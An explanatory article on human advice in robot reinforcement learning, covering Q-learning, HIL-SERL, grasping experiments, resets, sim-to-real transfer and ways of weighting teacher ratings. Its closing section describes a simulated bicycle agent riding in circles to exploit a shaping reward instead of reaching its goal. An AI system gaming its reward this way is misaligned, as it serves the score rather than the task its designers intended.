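# Human advice in real-world reinforcement learning for robots

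## Reinforcement learning and advice from outside

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trying actions and tracking the reward that follows, without needing worked answers. On a physical robot, where every attempt takes time and can damage something, learning from reward alone is often too slow to be practical. Engineers therefore add information that the robot did not gather for itself, called advice. A person might demonstrate the task, rate the robot's attempts, suggest a move or take the controls for a few seconds. The person or machine that supplies the advice is called the teacher.

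### One task, step by step

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm at the University of California, Berkeley, to insert a memory card into its slot on a computer motherboard. The arm starts with the card already in its gripper. It has to line the card up with narrow openings at both ends of the slot and then press down. Slightly too much force tilts the card in the gripper, and too little leaves it half inserted. Later work, such as *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), still uses their system, HIL-SERL, as a starting point.

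The learning program receives an observation ten times a second: images from two cameras on the wrist, the position and velocity of the gripper, and the forces and torques acting on it. It responds with an action, six numbers that set how fast the gripper should move along three axes and turn about them. One attempt, or episode, lasts at most 100 steps, or ten seconds. A scripted motion, called the reset, then returns the arm to a starting position that varies at random over a range of 4 cm in each horizontal direction and 6 degrees of rotation.

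The reward is the number the learner tries to accumulate. Here it is positive, say 1, when the card is fully in the slot, and 0 otherwise. An image classifier detects whether the card is fully inserted from the wrist cameras' images, with 97% accuracy. A reward given only for success is called sparse.

The robot's policy, written π, is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes. In HIL-SERL the policy is a neural network that turns each observation into a bell-shaped probability distribution over actions, from which the program draws one. Training should find the policy that makes this sum as large as possible on average:

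r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later reward count for less. Luo and colleagues set it to 0.97, so a success after 48 steps counts for 0.97⁴⁸, or about 0.23, and a success after 83 steps for about 0.08. These step counts correspond to the average times the robot arm took to insert the card, which were 4.8 seconds with reinforcement learning and 8.3 seconds with a policy that imitated people and was trained on a comparable amount of human data. They attribute the difference in speed to discounting, since imitation does not penalise a slow success.

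### Values and the Q-learning update

The reward arrives at the end of an episode, but the robot has to choose an action now. Value functions bridge the gap. V(s) is the discounted future reward that the robot can expect from state s if it follows its policy. (The state is the situation of the robot and its surroundings, for which the observation stands in.) Q(s, a) is what it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. In the notation of Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, the two depend on each other like this:

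V(s) = Σₐ π(s, a) Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ Pr(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V is the average of Q over the actions the policy might choose. Q is the immediate reward, R, plus the discounted value of the possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability. A robot facing a new task knows neither the rewards nor the probabilities, so it has to learn an estimate of V or Q, called a critic, from experience.

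Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, adjusts the estimate a little after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state just reached, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the adjustment. The bracketed term is the old estimate subtracted from a better-informed one that includes what has just happened.

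As an example with invented numbers, suppose the card is slightly to the left of the slot and the current estimate for "move right" is 0.20. The arm moves right and lines up the card. It receives no reward yet, but the best action in the new state, "press down", has an estimate of 0.80. With γ = 0.97 and α = 0.1, the better-informed estimate for "move right" is 0 + 0.97 × 0.80 = 0.776. This is 0.576 above the old estimate, and the update adds a tenth of the difference, raising "move right" from 0.20 to 0.2576. Next the arm presses down, the card goes in, and the episode ends with a reward of 1. "Press down" rises from 0.80 to 0.82. The next time the arm moves right from the same place, the better-informed estimate will be 0.97 × 0.82, slightly higher than before. Value therefore spreads backwards from the final success to the actions that led to it, one step per update.

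Taking the maximum over a′ is easy when there are only a few actions. In tasks that also require grasping, HIL-SERL takes this maximum for the gripper's actions, since a single gripper can only open, close or stay as it is. The six-number motion allows infinitely many actions, so for these the system uses an actor-critic method, in which the policy network (the actor) learns to propose actions that the critic scores highly. The actor's proposal replaces the maximum.

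### Exploration under a sparse reward

The same arithmetic shows why sparse rewards are hard to learn from. If a new learner starts with every estimate at 0, each update before the first success computes 0 + 0.97 × 0 − 0 and changes nothing. A neural network starts with small random values, but these carry no information about the slot either. The robot therefore has to succeed by chance before it can begin to learn how to succeed.

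Exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain to learn from them. The simple ε-greedy method takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q. Softmax selection can choose any action but favours those with higher Q. HIL-SERL adds a bonus for randomness to the policy's objective so that the policy does not settle on one motion too early.

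None of this works well when success requires a hundred well-chosen motions in a row. When Luo and colleagues ran their learner without human demonstrations or corrections, it never succeeded at inserting the memory card or at either of the other two tasks in the comparison. With both demonstrations and corrections, it inserted the card in all 100 test trials after an hour and a half of training.

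### Learning from someone else's actions

The Q-learning update uses a state, an action, a reward and the next state, regardless of who chose the action. Methods with this property are called off-policy. They can learn from data that a different policy collected, such as an older version of the robot's own policy or a person at the controls. By contrast, REINFORCE, a classic algorithm that adjusts the policy directly without a critic, needs fresh episodes from the current policy for each update.

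An off-policy learner stores its past transitions (state, action, reward and next state) in a replay buffer and samples from them repeatedly during training. HIL-SERL uses two buffers, one that starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations and another that collects data from the robot's practice. When the operator takes over during an attempt, the transitions from the operator's actions go into both buffers, while those from the robot's own actions go only into the practice buffer. Each training batch draws half its data from each buffer.

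That even split matters because the demonstrations are a small share of the data. The memory-card run produced 32,000 transitions, about 53 minutes of motion. Its 20 initial demonstrations, at no more than 100 steps each, could supply at most 2,000. In a single pooled buffer, they would have made up at most 6% of the data by the end of training.

### What counts as advice

Turing (1950) described a "child machine" that repeats whatever came before a reward signal and avoids whatever came before a punishment. He pointed out that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments. His example was a child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, and who would end up very sore. Turing therefore wanted additional "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could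 give orders in a symbolic language. His argument also applies to the memory card task, where a ten-second attempt yields roughly one yes or no, whereas a demonstration of the same length contains a hundred actions of six numbers each.

McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, went further and made being told things the basis for learning. He argued that interesting behaviours are too rare for a machine to find by trying arbitrary ones, and that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it. His proposed Advice Taker would accept statements in a formal language and deduce what to do. Told that its user is at a desk at home, that the car is also at home and that the user wants to be at the airport, it would conclude that the user should walk to the car and drive to the airport. This was only a plan, and when McCarthy presented it in 1958, the philosopher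 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said it belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". According to Najar and Chetouani, the first advice-taking system to be built came around 1980 and played cards using rules and heuristics that people wrote as program expressions. Learning from reward also took decades to mature. ACM, the computing society that gives the Turing Award, dates the formulation of reinforcement learning as a general framework to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton's work in the early 1980s.

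Researchers still disagree about what "advice" covers. In *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) define information as external if it originates outside the learner's interaction with its environment. A friend's warning about some berries is external information, whereas falling ill after eating them is learning from the environment. Bignold and colleagues argue that treating the friend as part of the environment would needlessly handicap the learner, which would have to work out by trial and error what a word such as "left" means when the designer could build the meaning in.

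Rewards are hard to classify under this definition. To train a success classifier, the Berkeley group typically steered the arm by hand to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, so the reward contained human knowledge before learning began. Researchers usually treat the reward for the task itself as part of the environment, and anything a person adds to it, such as a bonus for pointing a simulated bicycle towards its goal, as outside information.

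Najar and Chetouani define advice more narrowly, as whatever a teacher can communicate "without executing the task". This excludes demonstrations, which they leave to other surveys. In what follows, advice includes demonstrations. The narrower definition would divide the human input in HIL-SERL, where an operator who briefly takes over is performing part of the task, and the resulting data goes into the same buffer as the demonstrations.

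### Sorting advice by form and timing

| Form of advice | Example with the memory card | Does the teacher perform the task? | Actions concerned | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instruction | "Don't press until both ends are in line" | No | Future | Before learning |
| Demonstration | Steering the arm through a whole insertion | Yes | Future | Before learning |
| Action advice | "Left", or "that should have been left" | No | Future or past | During learning |
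| Evaluative feedback | Rating an attempt, or choosing the better of two | No | Past | During learning |
| Intervention | Taking control when the card starts to tilt | Yes, in part | Future | During learning |

A teacher who gives demonstrations or intervenes must be able to operate the robot well enough to insert the card. At Berkeley, teachers did this by guiding the arm with a three-dimensional mouse. A teacher who only rates attempts does not need this skill, but must be able to recognise a good attempt.

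Advice about future actions steers what the robot tries next, either by narrowing the options to a few or by naming a single action. Advice about past actions leaves the robot to infer what to do in future. "Wrong" rules out one action, whereas "wrong, it should have been left" also gives the correct one. Najar and Chetouani call the latter corrective feedback, which the table lists under action advice.

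Chatbot developers use a form of human advice called evaluative feedback when they collect people's choices between pairs of answers, fit a reward model to those choices, and train the chatbot by reinforcement learning to score well on it. The robotic counterpart of this method infers a reward from people's preferences between recorded movements. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, a survey by Najar and Chetouani (2020, preprint), lists that counterpart as one entry in a much older and wider range of advice that also includes instructions and guidance.

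Bignold and colleagues distinguish planned assistance, which is given at a fixed point, from interactive assistance, which can be given at any time during learning. Their example of planned assistance comes from simulated robot football. Before training, the designers gave the defending team two rules: move closer to the ball if it is far away, and do something with it if it is near. Even with such crude advice, the team did better than one that started with none. Planned assistance requires the designer to foresee what the learner will need, while an interactive teacher can respond to mistakes as they happen but has to keep watching for them. HIL-SERL combines the two. It uses demonstrations before training, and during training an operator steps in, often at first and then less as the arm improves.

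## What exploration costs a physical robot

Without human help, the Berkeley arm never inserted the memory card. In a computer game, the learner could play for longer, since a program can play thousands of games overnight and losing does no damage. A robot can practise only as fast as its motors move, and somebody has to pick up whatever it drops. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, describe nine obstacles that keep reinforcement learning out of practical use, including scarce data, delays and safety limits. Nearly all nine apply to a robot arm. They also point out that a real system usually has no separate place to practise, so mistakes made while exploring have real consequences.

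### Robot hours

Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (*QT-Opt*, 2018) trained seven robot arms at Google to pick objects out of a bin and tested them on objects not in the training data. Each attempt lasted at most 20 steps. An arm received a reward of 1 if it ended the attempt holding an object above a certain height, and lost 0.05 for every earlier step, which favored quick grasps.

Their algorithm, QT-Opt, is a version of Q-learning for continuous motion. It trains only a critic, whereas HIL-SERL also trains an actor. To choose each action, QT-Opt draws 64 candidates at random, scores them with the critic and fits a bell-shaped distribution to the best six. Then it draws 64 more from that distribution and scores those too. Because the method is off-policy, the team could keep training on old grasps after changing the program.

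The arms made about 580,000 grasp attempts in about 800 robot hours, or roughly five seconds per attempt. If the arms shared the work equally, each was in motion for less than five days in total. The work was spread over four months because the data came from several separate experiments, each building on the one before.

A policy trained on these attempts alone picked up unfamiliar objects 87% of the time. The arms made another 28,000 grasps while training continued, which raised this to 96%. Kalashnikov and colleagues think the extra grasps helped so much because they tested the policy's own choices and quickly exposed which of its estimates were too optimistic. The policy also learned tricks that nobody had programmed, such as knocking over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to grasp.

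Even in this project, the team supplemented trial and error with a simple script, because random movements would rarely have picked anything up. The script moved the gripper in roughly sensible ways and succeeded 15 to 30% of the time. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2021) report in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the script made 200,000 of the attempts. At those success rates, it gave the learner about 30,000 to 60,000 successful grasps to start from. The script contained human knowledge about grasping, so it counts as advice in the broad sense used here.

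Changing robots can mean collecting the data again. *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (2019) describes a follow-up in which the team used a different robot and different objects, and gathered 559,642 new grasp attempts over five months. The original algorithm, trained on the new data, succeeded in 70% of its grasps on a small bin-emptying test.

Other skills have needed far less practice. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that off-policy methods need about a tenth as much data as methods that must use fresh episodes from the current policy. Model-based methods, which learn to predict the effects of actions and then plan with those predictions, can need only a tenth of that. A four-legged robot learned to walk from scratch with two hours of data using an off-policy method, and a model-based method later needed only five minutes. But these robots were learning a single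 skill in a laboratory. The grasping policy had to handle new objects, and Ibarz and colleagues attribute the amount of data it needed to the variety this required.

Robot time also limits how well researchers can test their methods. Results in reinforcement learning often vary between runs of the same program, so a careful comparison would repeat each run several times. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand with 16 joints on five tasks. They ran each method only once per task, with one operator, because repeating the training would have taken too much robot time, and they note that earlier studies on real robots did the same. Differences between methods in such studies may therefore be partly due to chance.

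### Resets, wear and drift

After each attempt, something or someone has to put the robot and its objects back. Ibarz and colleagues describe two experiments in which people did this by hand. In one, a person returned a hockey puck so the robot could hit it again. In the other, a person carried a walking robot back to its starting point whenever it reached the end of a five-metre track. Both experiments ended when the people doing the resets began to feel back pain. By then, the experiments had produced only a few hours of data, from fewer than 1,000 trials.

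The grasping project avoided this problem through its choice of task. The bin's raised sides kept the objects within reach, and an arm could reset the scene just by opening its gripper above the bin. One person could look after all seven robots. Staff swapped the objects every four hours during the working day and left the arms running unattended at night and at weekends. Few tasks are this easy to reset. For example, someone has to unscrew the cap before a robot can practise screwing it onto a bottle again, and supply more food for a robot that is learning to cut it.

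Exploration also strains the robot physically. Random changes between actions make the motors jerk, which can damage the gears, and a robot that has not yet learned to balance keeps falling over. Engineers can smooth the random motion, for instance by making each change depend on the previous one, but this takes extra tuning.

Slow wear causes a less obvious problem by changing the task while the robot is learning it. Ibarz and colleagues found that wear on the gripper's fingers lowered one grasping policy's performance by five percentage points after as few as 800 grasps on a single robot. At the average pace of the QT-Opt arms, 800 grasps take little more than an hour. In extreme cases, a robot's mechanics changed so much that a walking policy stopped working within weeks.

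This drift can also spoil comparisons. If researchers test one policy on Monday and another on Friday, the second may do worse only because the robot's fingers are older. Ibarz and colleagues therefore recommend side-by-side tests. The surroundings change too. Their team discovered that the ceiling lights had been switching off automatically for part of the night, so a batch of images was nearly black.

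### Safety, rewards and delays

Engineers usually restrict what an exploring robot can do so that it doesn't break things or hurt someone. In the grasping project, a program rejected any candidate action that would have taken the gripper outside the space above the bin or broken a limit on the arm's motion. A force sensor at the wrist can stop an arm when it hits something. Checking actions beforehand works well for whatever the engineers have modelled, such as the walls of the bin, but a geometric model of the bin does not include a hand that someone puts into it.

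Caution also makes learning slower. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that a learner that avoids risky actions collects data from only a small part of possible situations. It may know little about what to do when something goes wrong. A person watched Yin and colleagues' robot hand train and took over when it was about to drop an object or leave its workspace. Such supervision protects the equipment but takes up the person's time.

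The robot also needs a way to tell whether it has succeeded. A simulator tracks the position of every object, but a real robot has to estimate it from sensor data. After a grasp, the QT-Opt arms dropped the object back into the bin, and a program compared camera images to check whether anything had been in the gripper. For a door-opening task, engineers attached a motion sensor to measure the angles of the door and its handle. For walking, engineers used a motion-capture system to measure the robot's speed. These methods are reasonable in a laboratory, but a household robot would need a different one for every chore.

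Small errors in detecting success matter most early in training, when success is rare. Suppose a robot succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and its detector wrongly reports success after 3% of failures. The robot would receive about 30 false rewards and one correct one, so it would mostly learn to repeat behavior that triggers false reports.

Delays also cause problems. The Q-learning update assumes that an action takes effect in the state the robot observed, but the robot keeps moving while the camera sends its image and the program computes a response, which can take from milliseconds to seconds. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, a gripper travelling at 10 cm a second moves 2 cm before the command arrives. Ibarz and colleagues tested two leading off-policy algorithms, one of them QT-Opt, on simulated walking and grasping. Both learned efficiently with no delay but failed when the delay was increased.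 A simple fix is to include recent observations and actions in the learner's input, so that it can estimate where the robot will be when the command takes effect.

### Twenty correct choices in a row

A small invented example shows how these costs multiply. A task consists of 20 choices between two options, and the robot receives a reward only if it gets all 20 right. Any mistake sends it back to the start. If it chooses at random, its chance of success on each attempt is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The expected number of actions before the first success is

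2 + 2² + 2³ + … + 2²⁰ = 2²¹ − 2 = 2,097,150

At ten actions a second, a robot needs 58 hours to take about 2.1 million actions. It also has to reset about a million times, which adds about 121 days if each reset takes ten seconds.

Suppose a teacher supplies the right choice 80% of the time and the robot guesses the rest. Half of its guesses are right, so each step succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The chance of 20 correct steps in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the robot needs about eight attempts on average. Those attempts take less than 90 seconds in total, including resets.

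The teacher need not be very good. If the advice is wrong 20% of the time and the robot follows it anyway, each step succeeds with probability 0.8. The expected number of attempts rises to about 87, which still takes only 15 minutes.

| Source of the choices | Average attempts | Time in motion | Time on resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,048,576 | 58 hours | 121 days |
| Teacher right 80% of the time, otherwise wrong | 87 | 43 seconds | 14 minutes |
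| Teacher right 80% of the time, otherwise random | 8 | 7 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Random, but the robot remembers which choices were wrong | 11 | 13 seconds | 100 seconds |

The last row shows that the enormous figures in the first row depend on the random robot learning nothing from its failures. If it treated each restart as proof that its latest choice was wrong, it would make only ten mistakes on average before it knew the whole sequence. The Q-learner described earlier cannot do this if only success earns a reward. A penalty for each restart would solve the problem here, but on a real robot it is often harder to identify the mistake. A card that jams at the end of an attempt may have been slightly crooked since the third second, and the robot will never be in exactly the same position again.

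### Whitehead's critic and observer

According to Bignold and colleagues, researchers have argued since the early days of reinforcement learning that it would need outside information to handle real-world problems. Steven Whitehead put the argument in mathematical form in *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning* (1991), where he compared an ordinary Q-learner with two learners that had help.

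One learner had an outside critic, an adviser rather than a learned value estimate, which commented on the learner's actions soon after each one. The learner could therefore find out whether an early move was good before reaching the goal. The other learner watched another agent and updated its own estimates as if it had taken that agent's actions itself.

Without help, the learner's expected search time could grow exponentially with the size of the problem. With either kind of help, it grew at most in proportion to the number of states, and under favourable conditions it depended only on the length of the best route to the goal. In the 20-choice task, this reduces the number of attempts from a million to about ten.

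The proofs apply only to problems where the learner starts with no knowledge, has one goal to reach, and can undo any action. The exponential result also depends on random actions being more likely to lead away from the goal than towards it. A robot that snaps a part in two cannot undo that action, so the proofs do not apply to it.

The help also has to be good. Whitehead's critic can tell right actions from wrong ones, and the observer can recognise the states, actions and rewards of the agent it watches. Recognising these is hard for a robot watching a person. A camera can show a hand pushing in a memory card, but it does not directly measure the force, and a two-finger gripper could not copy the hand's movements. Having the person steer the robot avoids this difficulty, because the robot records its own positions and commands.

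### Practising in simulation

The robot could instead explore in a simulator, where parts do not wear out, resets are instant, and a computer can run thousands of robots at once. If the resulting policy works on the real machine, this avoids most of the problems above and removes much of the need for a teacher.

Walking is the best evidence for this view. In 2021, Ibarz and colleagues wrote that simulated robots did backflips and put on clothes while real ones still struggled to learn to walk. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) described how the company's humanoid robot learned to walk entirely in simulation. Figure trained one policy on thousands of simulated copies of the robot, gathering years of experience in a few hours. The policy then ran unchanged on ten real robots.

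The main technique is domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's physics during training. Each of Figure's simulated robots had slightly different physical properties and faced different terrain, motor behaviour, slips and shoves. A policy that handles all these variations has a good chance of handling the real robot, whose exact properties nobody knows. Figure also added a fast control loop on the real robot, running about a thousand times a second, to correct for errors in the simulated motors.

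Course slides from Stanford (2026) describe another common method, which has two stages. First, a policy learns to walk in simulation using information available only there, such as ground friction and the forces at each foot. A second policy, which will run on the robot, then learns to imitate the first using only what the robot's own sensors can measure, such as its joint angles.

Some researchers expect simulation to do the same for household and factory work. Vedder (2026), in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, argues that robotics will follow the path of language models, which first learned by imitating text and now spend most of their training in reinforcement learning environments. Robot models that learn by imitation are still unreliable, and Vedder thinks it impractical for people to correct them on every new task. The proposed answer is to copy real scenes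 into a conventional physics simulator, practise there, and transfer the result back to the robot. (Pretraining also provides a better starting point than random motion, and Vedder notes that GPT-6 Astra can already control robots on basic tasks without special training.)

Companies are investing in the same idea. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) announced that the company had taken over SceniX, a firm that turns a single physical task into many simulated variations. World Labs sells simulated worlds, so it has a commercial interest here, but its complaint that failures on real robots are slow to find and costly to recover from matches the grasping teams' experience.

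Manipulation has proved harder to transfer than walking. Lee (2026) writes in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that the approach that worked for Figure does not work as well for many other tasks. One likely reason is that a simulator for walking mostly has to model the ground and the robot's own body, which its makers can measure. A simulator for manipulation must also model each object accurately. A few numbers describe the position of a rigid block, but a towel can fold in endless ways, and its behaviour depends on how stiff and slippery it is.

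Ibarz and colleagues report that a grasping policy trained with QT-Opt only in simulation picked up 70% of objects on a real robot. After 5,000 real grasps, its success rate rose to 91%, a level that had previously taken more than 500,000 real grasps. Simulation therefore replaced about 99% of the real practice, but the remaining 1% still cut the failure rate from 30% to 9%.

Small errors matter most at the moment of contact. In *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, Hughes (2026) tested a policy trained in simulation to pick up objects with a rigid gripper. When the table was 6 mm higher than expected, the real robot lifted the object in 36.7% of attempts and triggered a safety stop in 53.3%. Fitting a gripper that gives slightly on contact raised the success rate to 63.3% and cut safety stops to 16.7%.

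This result supports both sides. It confirms that a policy trained in a modern simulator can fail because of a difference of a few millimetres. But the improvement came from a softer gripper, with no further training of the policy, so better hardware is an alternative to real practice for closing the gap between simulation and reality.

New equipment may not have a good simulator. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) point out in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that many real systems have none and that building one can be extremely difficult. Yin and colleagues say that accurate simulation reduces the burden, but that a new hand, task and set of controls still require practice on the real robot. This is their judgment from experience, and they did not test a simulated alternative. Walking went quickly from a hard problem to a solved one, so learning to handle contact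 may not always require real practice. For now, most of the exploration in some manipulation tasks can happen in simulation, but the last part often has to happen on the robot.

Simulation makes each attempt faster but no more likely to succeed, so a robot still needs advice. A random learner could finish the 20-choice task quickly in simulation, but with 40 choices it would need about 2.2 trillion actions. Ten thousand simulated robots, each making ten choices a second, would take more than eight months. With the teacher who is right 80% of the time, a single robot would need about 68 attempts. Figure gave its simulated humanoids this kind of help by rewarding them for matching reference recordings of human walking. The company explains that without these recordings, a policy might settle on a gait that works but does not look human.

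### Learning to reset

A robot that practises in the real world can learn to perform its own resets, an approach called reset-free learning. In *Leave No Trace* (2018), Eysenbach and colleagues trained two policies together, one to do the task and the other to return the robot to the starting state. The reset policy has its own critic, which estimates how likely the robot is to get back from a given position. If a planned action would make a return too unlikely, the robot abandons the attempt and resets before taking that action.

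A recovery policy can protect a robot from damage. Ibarz and colleagues describe a walking robot that switches to one when its value estimates predict a fall. The walking and recovery policies both keep learning from the resulting data, and training them together greatly reduced the number of falls.

A robot that resets itself spares people a tedious and sometimes painful job, but it does not necessarily save time. In the 20-choice example with random choices, a robot that needed ten seconds for each reset would still spend 121 days resetting. It also has to learn how to reset, which can be as hard as the original task. Unscrewing a bottle cap, for example, takes about as much skill as screwing it on.

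Ibarz and colleagues add that *Leave No Trace* dealt only with tasks that have a single starting point the robot can reach from most other states. A self-driving car, for example, cannot safely reverse down the road to try a junction again. Some actions, such as welding two pieces of metal together or slicing a tomato, cannot be undone by any policy, so someone has to bring new materials or a second robot has to learn to fetch them.

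## Where advice enters the learning process

In the 20-choice task, the robot simply did what the teacher suggested. A reinforcement learner can use the same suggestion in several other ways, some of which affect its behaviour long after the teacher has left. Najar and Chetouani describe learning as a chain in which rewards determine the value function, the value function determines the policy, and the policy produces each decision. Advice can enter at any of these four points. (REINFORCE, which has no critic, skips the value function.)

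### One suggestion, four entry points

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the memory card is slightly to the left of its slot and the robot can move left or right. Its estimates are Q(left) = 0.5 and Q(right) = 0.4, so it is about to move the wrong way. Both estimates match its experience so far, so neither would change without advice. A teacher favours right, so H(right) = 1 and H(left) = 0, where H(s, a) is the teacher's rating of action a in state s. The program gives these ratings a weight of β = 0.3. The learning rate is 0.1 and the discount factor 0.97, as before.

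Advice can enter as extra reward:

R′ = R + βH

The teacher's rating now counts as part of the task. If the robot moves right, it receives a bonus of 0.3, and the Q-learning update raises Q(right) by a tenth of that, to 0.43. This is still below Q(left), which is 0.5, so the robot still favors left. Q(right) overtakes Q(left) only after four moves to the right. If the robot explores by choosing at random 10% of the time, it moves right on only 5% of its visits, so this would take about 80 visits. Q(right) then climbs towards 0.7, which raises the value of the action that brought the robot to this position from 0.485 to as much as 0.97 × 0.7 = 0.679. The robot therefore learns to return to places where it received praise.

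A faster method adds the rating to the value function:

Q′ = Q + βH

The value of "right" immediately becomes 0.7, so the robot moves right on this visit. Because Q′ also replaces Q in the updates, the estimate for the preceding action starts to rise too. But moving right then brings the value back towards the 0.4 that the robot's experience supports, with the first move lowering it from 0.7 to 0.67. If moving right never turns out better than expected, left has the highest value again after 11 such moves.

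Advice can also change the policy directly. An actor-critic learner can store a preference for each action and turn the preferences into probabilities with the softmax rule. If the preferences start at 0.5 for left and 0.4 for right, the robot moves right 47.5% of the time. Adding 0.3 to the preference for right raises this to 55%. Later learning may alter the change fairly soon, because the critic's estimates still favor left and push the policy back. Some versions scale the change so that praise has less effect on an action the robot already takes nearly every time.

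Finally, the program can add βH to Q only while it chooses an action. Right then scores 0.7 and the robot moves right, but the stored estimates remain 0.5 for left and 0.4 for right. On the next visit, without advice, it would move left. The advice has a lasting effect only through the experience it produces. If the robot finds that the position to the right is worth 0.8, the ordinary update raises Q(right) to about 0.44. For continuous motion, a program can blend the learner's proposed motion with the teacher's. If the learner proposes 1 cm a second to the left and the teacher 3 cm a second to the right, an equal blend moves the gripper right at 1 cm a second.

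| Entry point | Effect of the suggestion | Next choice | What lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Q(right) rises from 0.40 to 0.43 after one move right | Left | Higher estimates here and at earlier steps, for as long as the bonus continues |
| Value function | Right counts as 0.7 | Right | Higher estimates here and at earlier steps, until experience corrects them |
| Policy | The chance of moving right rises from 47.5% to 55% | Right, slightly more often than left | The new preference, until later learning changes it |
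| Decision | Right scores 0.7 for this choice only | Right | Only what the robot learns from the move |

The boundary between shaping a policy and biasing a decision depends on whether the program stores the teacher's advice. If it stores H and adds βH to every later choice in the same state, the teacher continues to influence behaviour, even though Q never changes. Najar and Chetouani count this as policy shaping, and reserve "decision biasing" for advice that the program uses once without storing it.

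### Experiments with the four entry points

Knox and Stone's *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) compared eight ways of using the same human ratings. The learner had to drive a simulated car out of a valley. The engine was too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car had to rock back and forth to gain speed. The learner lost 1 point per time step until the car reached the top. The ratings came from earlier sessions with TAMER, a method that learns only from human approval and disapproval. Nineteen people had trained TAMER models in those sessions, and Knox and Stone used two of the models, one from a typical trainer and one from the best.

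Over 500 episodes, adding the weighted ratings only during action selection gave the best results with both models. Supplying H as an extra input to the value function did worse than using no advice.

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, then tested the four most successful methods on a second simulated task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. They report that extra reward made no significant difference there, even at the best weight they tried. Two methods beat both the unaided learner and the ratings model on each task. One added βH during action selection. The other, with probability β, took the action with the highest predicted rating and otherwise let the learner choose. Adding βH to the value function worked better than extra reward but not as well as these two methods. Knox and Stone concluded that advice works best when it guides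 which actions the learner tries without changing its value updates.

Najar and Chetouani suggest that this is because a Q-value depends on how far away success is, while a rating usually does not. In the memory-card task, an action 10 steps before success should have a Q-value of about 0.74, and one 50 steps before it about 0.22. A teacher might reasonably call both good, but adding the same bonus to both distorts the value function. Comparing left with right in a single state requires no information about distance.

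The learner's starting estimates also affect how useful advice is. Many learners begin with optimistic estimates so that untried actions look attractive. In the car task, Knox and Stone found that this nearly always made advice less useful. Optimistic estimates can only go down, and the learner tried the advised actions first, so the estimates for those actions fell first. The actions that the teacher disliked then looked better by comparison. Starting with low estimates solved the problem.

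All this evidence comes from one learning algorithm tested in two small simulations with two or three possible actions. This evidence is a good reason to try action selection first, but the results could differ for a robot arm with a six-number action and a sparse reward.

### Why the teacher's weight shrinks

Knox and Stone describe human ratings as flawed but richer in information than the reward, which is flawless because it defines the task. Teachers make mistakes, get bored and settle for mediocre performance. Early in training, even a flawed rating is better than the robot's own estimate, which is not yet based on any experience. Later the robot's estimates may be more accurate than the teacher's judgment, but with a fixed β the ratings would continue to override them.

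Suppose left is the better move in the example. If β stayed at 0.3 during action selection, the robot would keep choosing right indefinitely, because 0.7 is more than 0.5. Knox and Stone reduced β by 2% after every episode. At that rate, β would fall below 0.1, the gap between the two estimates, after 55 episodes, and the robot would then go left. If the teacher was right, shrinking β should do little harm, because by then the robot has moved right many times and Q(right) should have risen from that experience.

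If β follows a fixed schedule, it may already be close to zero when a teacher steps in halfway through training. In their 2012 experiments, Knox and Stone therefore tied β to how recently the teacher had rated similar situations. β might be at 90% of its maximum near a freshly rated state and at 5% in parts of the task the teacher hadn't rated. Without new ratings, it decays everywhere.

This version outperformed the unaided learner on both tasks, whether teaching started at the beginning or after 20 to 25 episodes. In the pole task, even the weakest combination earned almost twice as much reward as the unaided learner. But each combination had only three runs, too few for statistical significance, and one of the researchers was the teacher.

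### The bicycle that rode in circles

Extra reward can slow learning down, and it can also change which behaviour is best. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because each lap earned reward on the way towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

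Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the problem with a line of four positions leading to a goal worth 100 points. The learner loses 1 point for every move between positions. If the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so each round trip earns 1 point. Without discounting, a learner that goes back and forth forever collects more points than one that reaches the goal.

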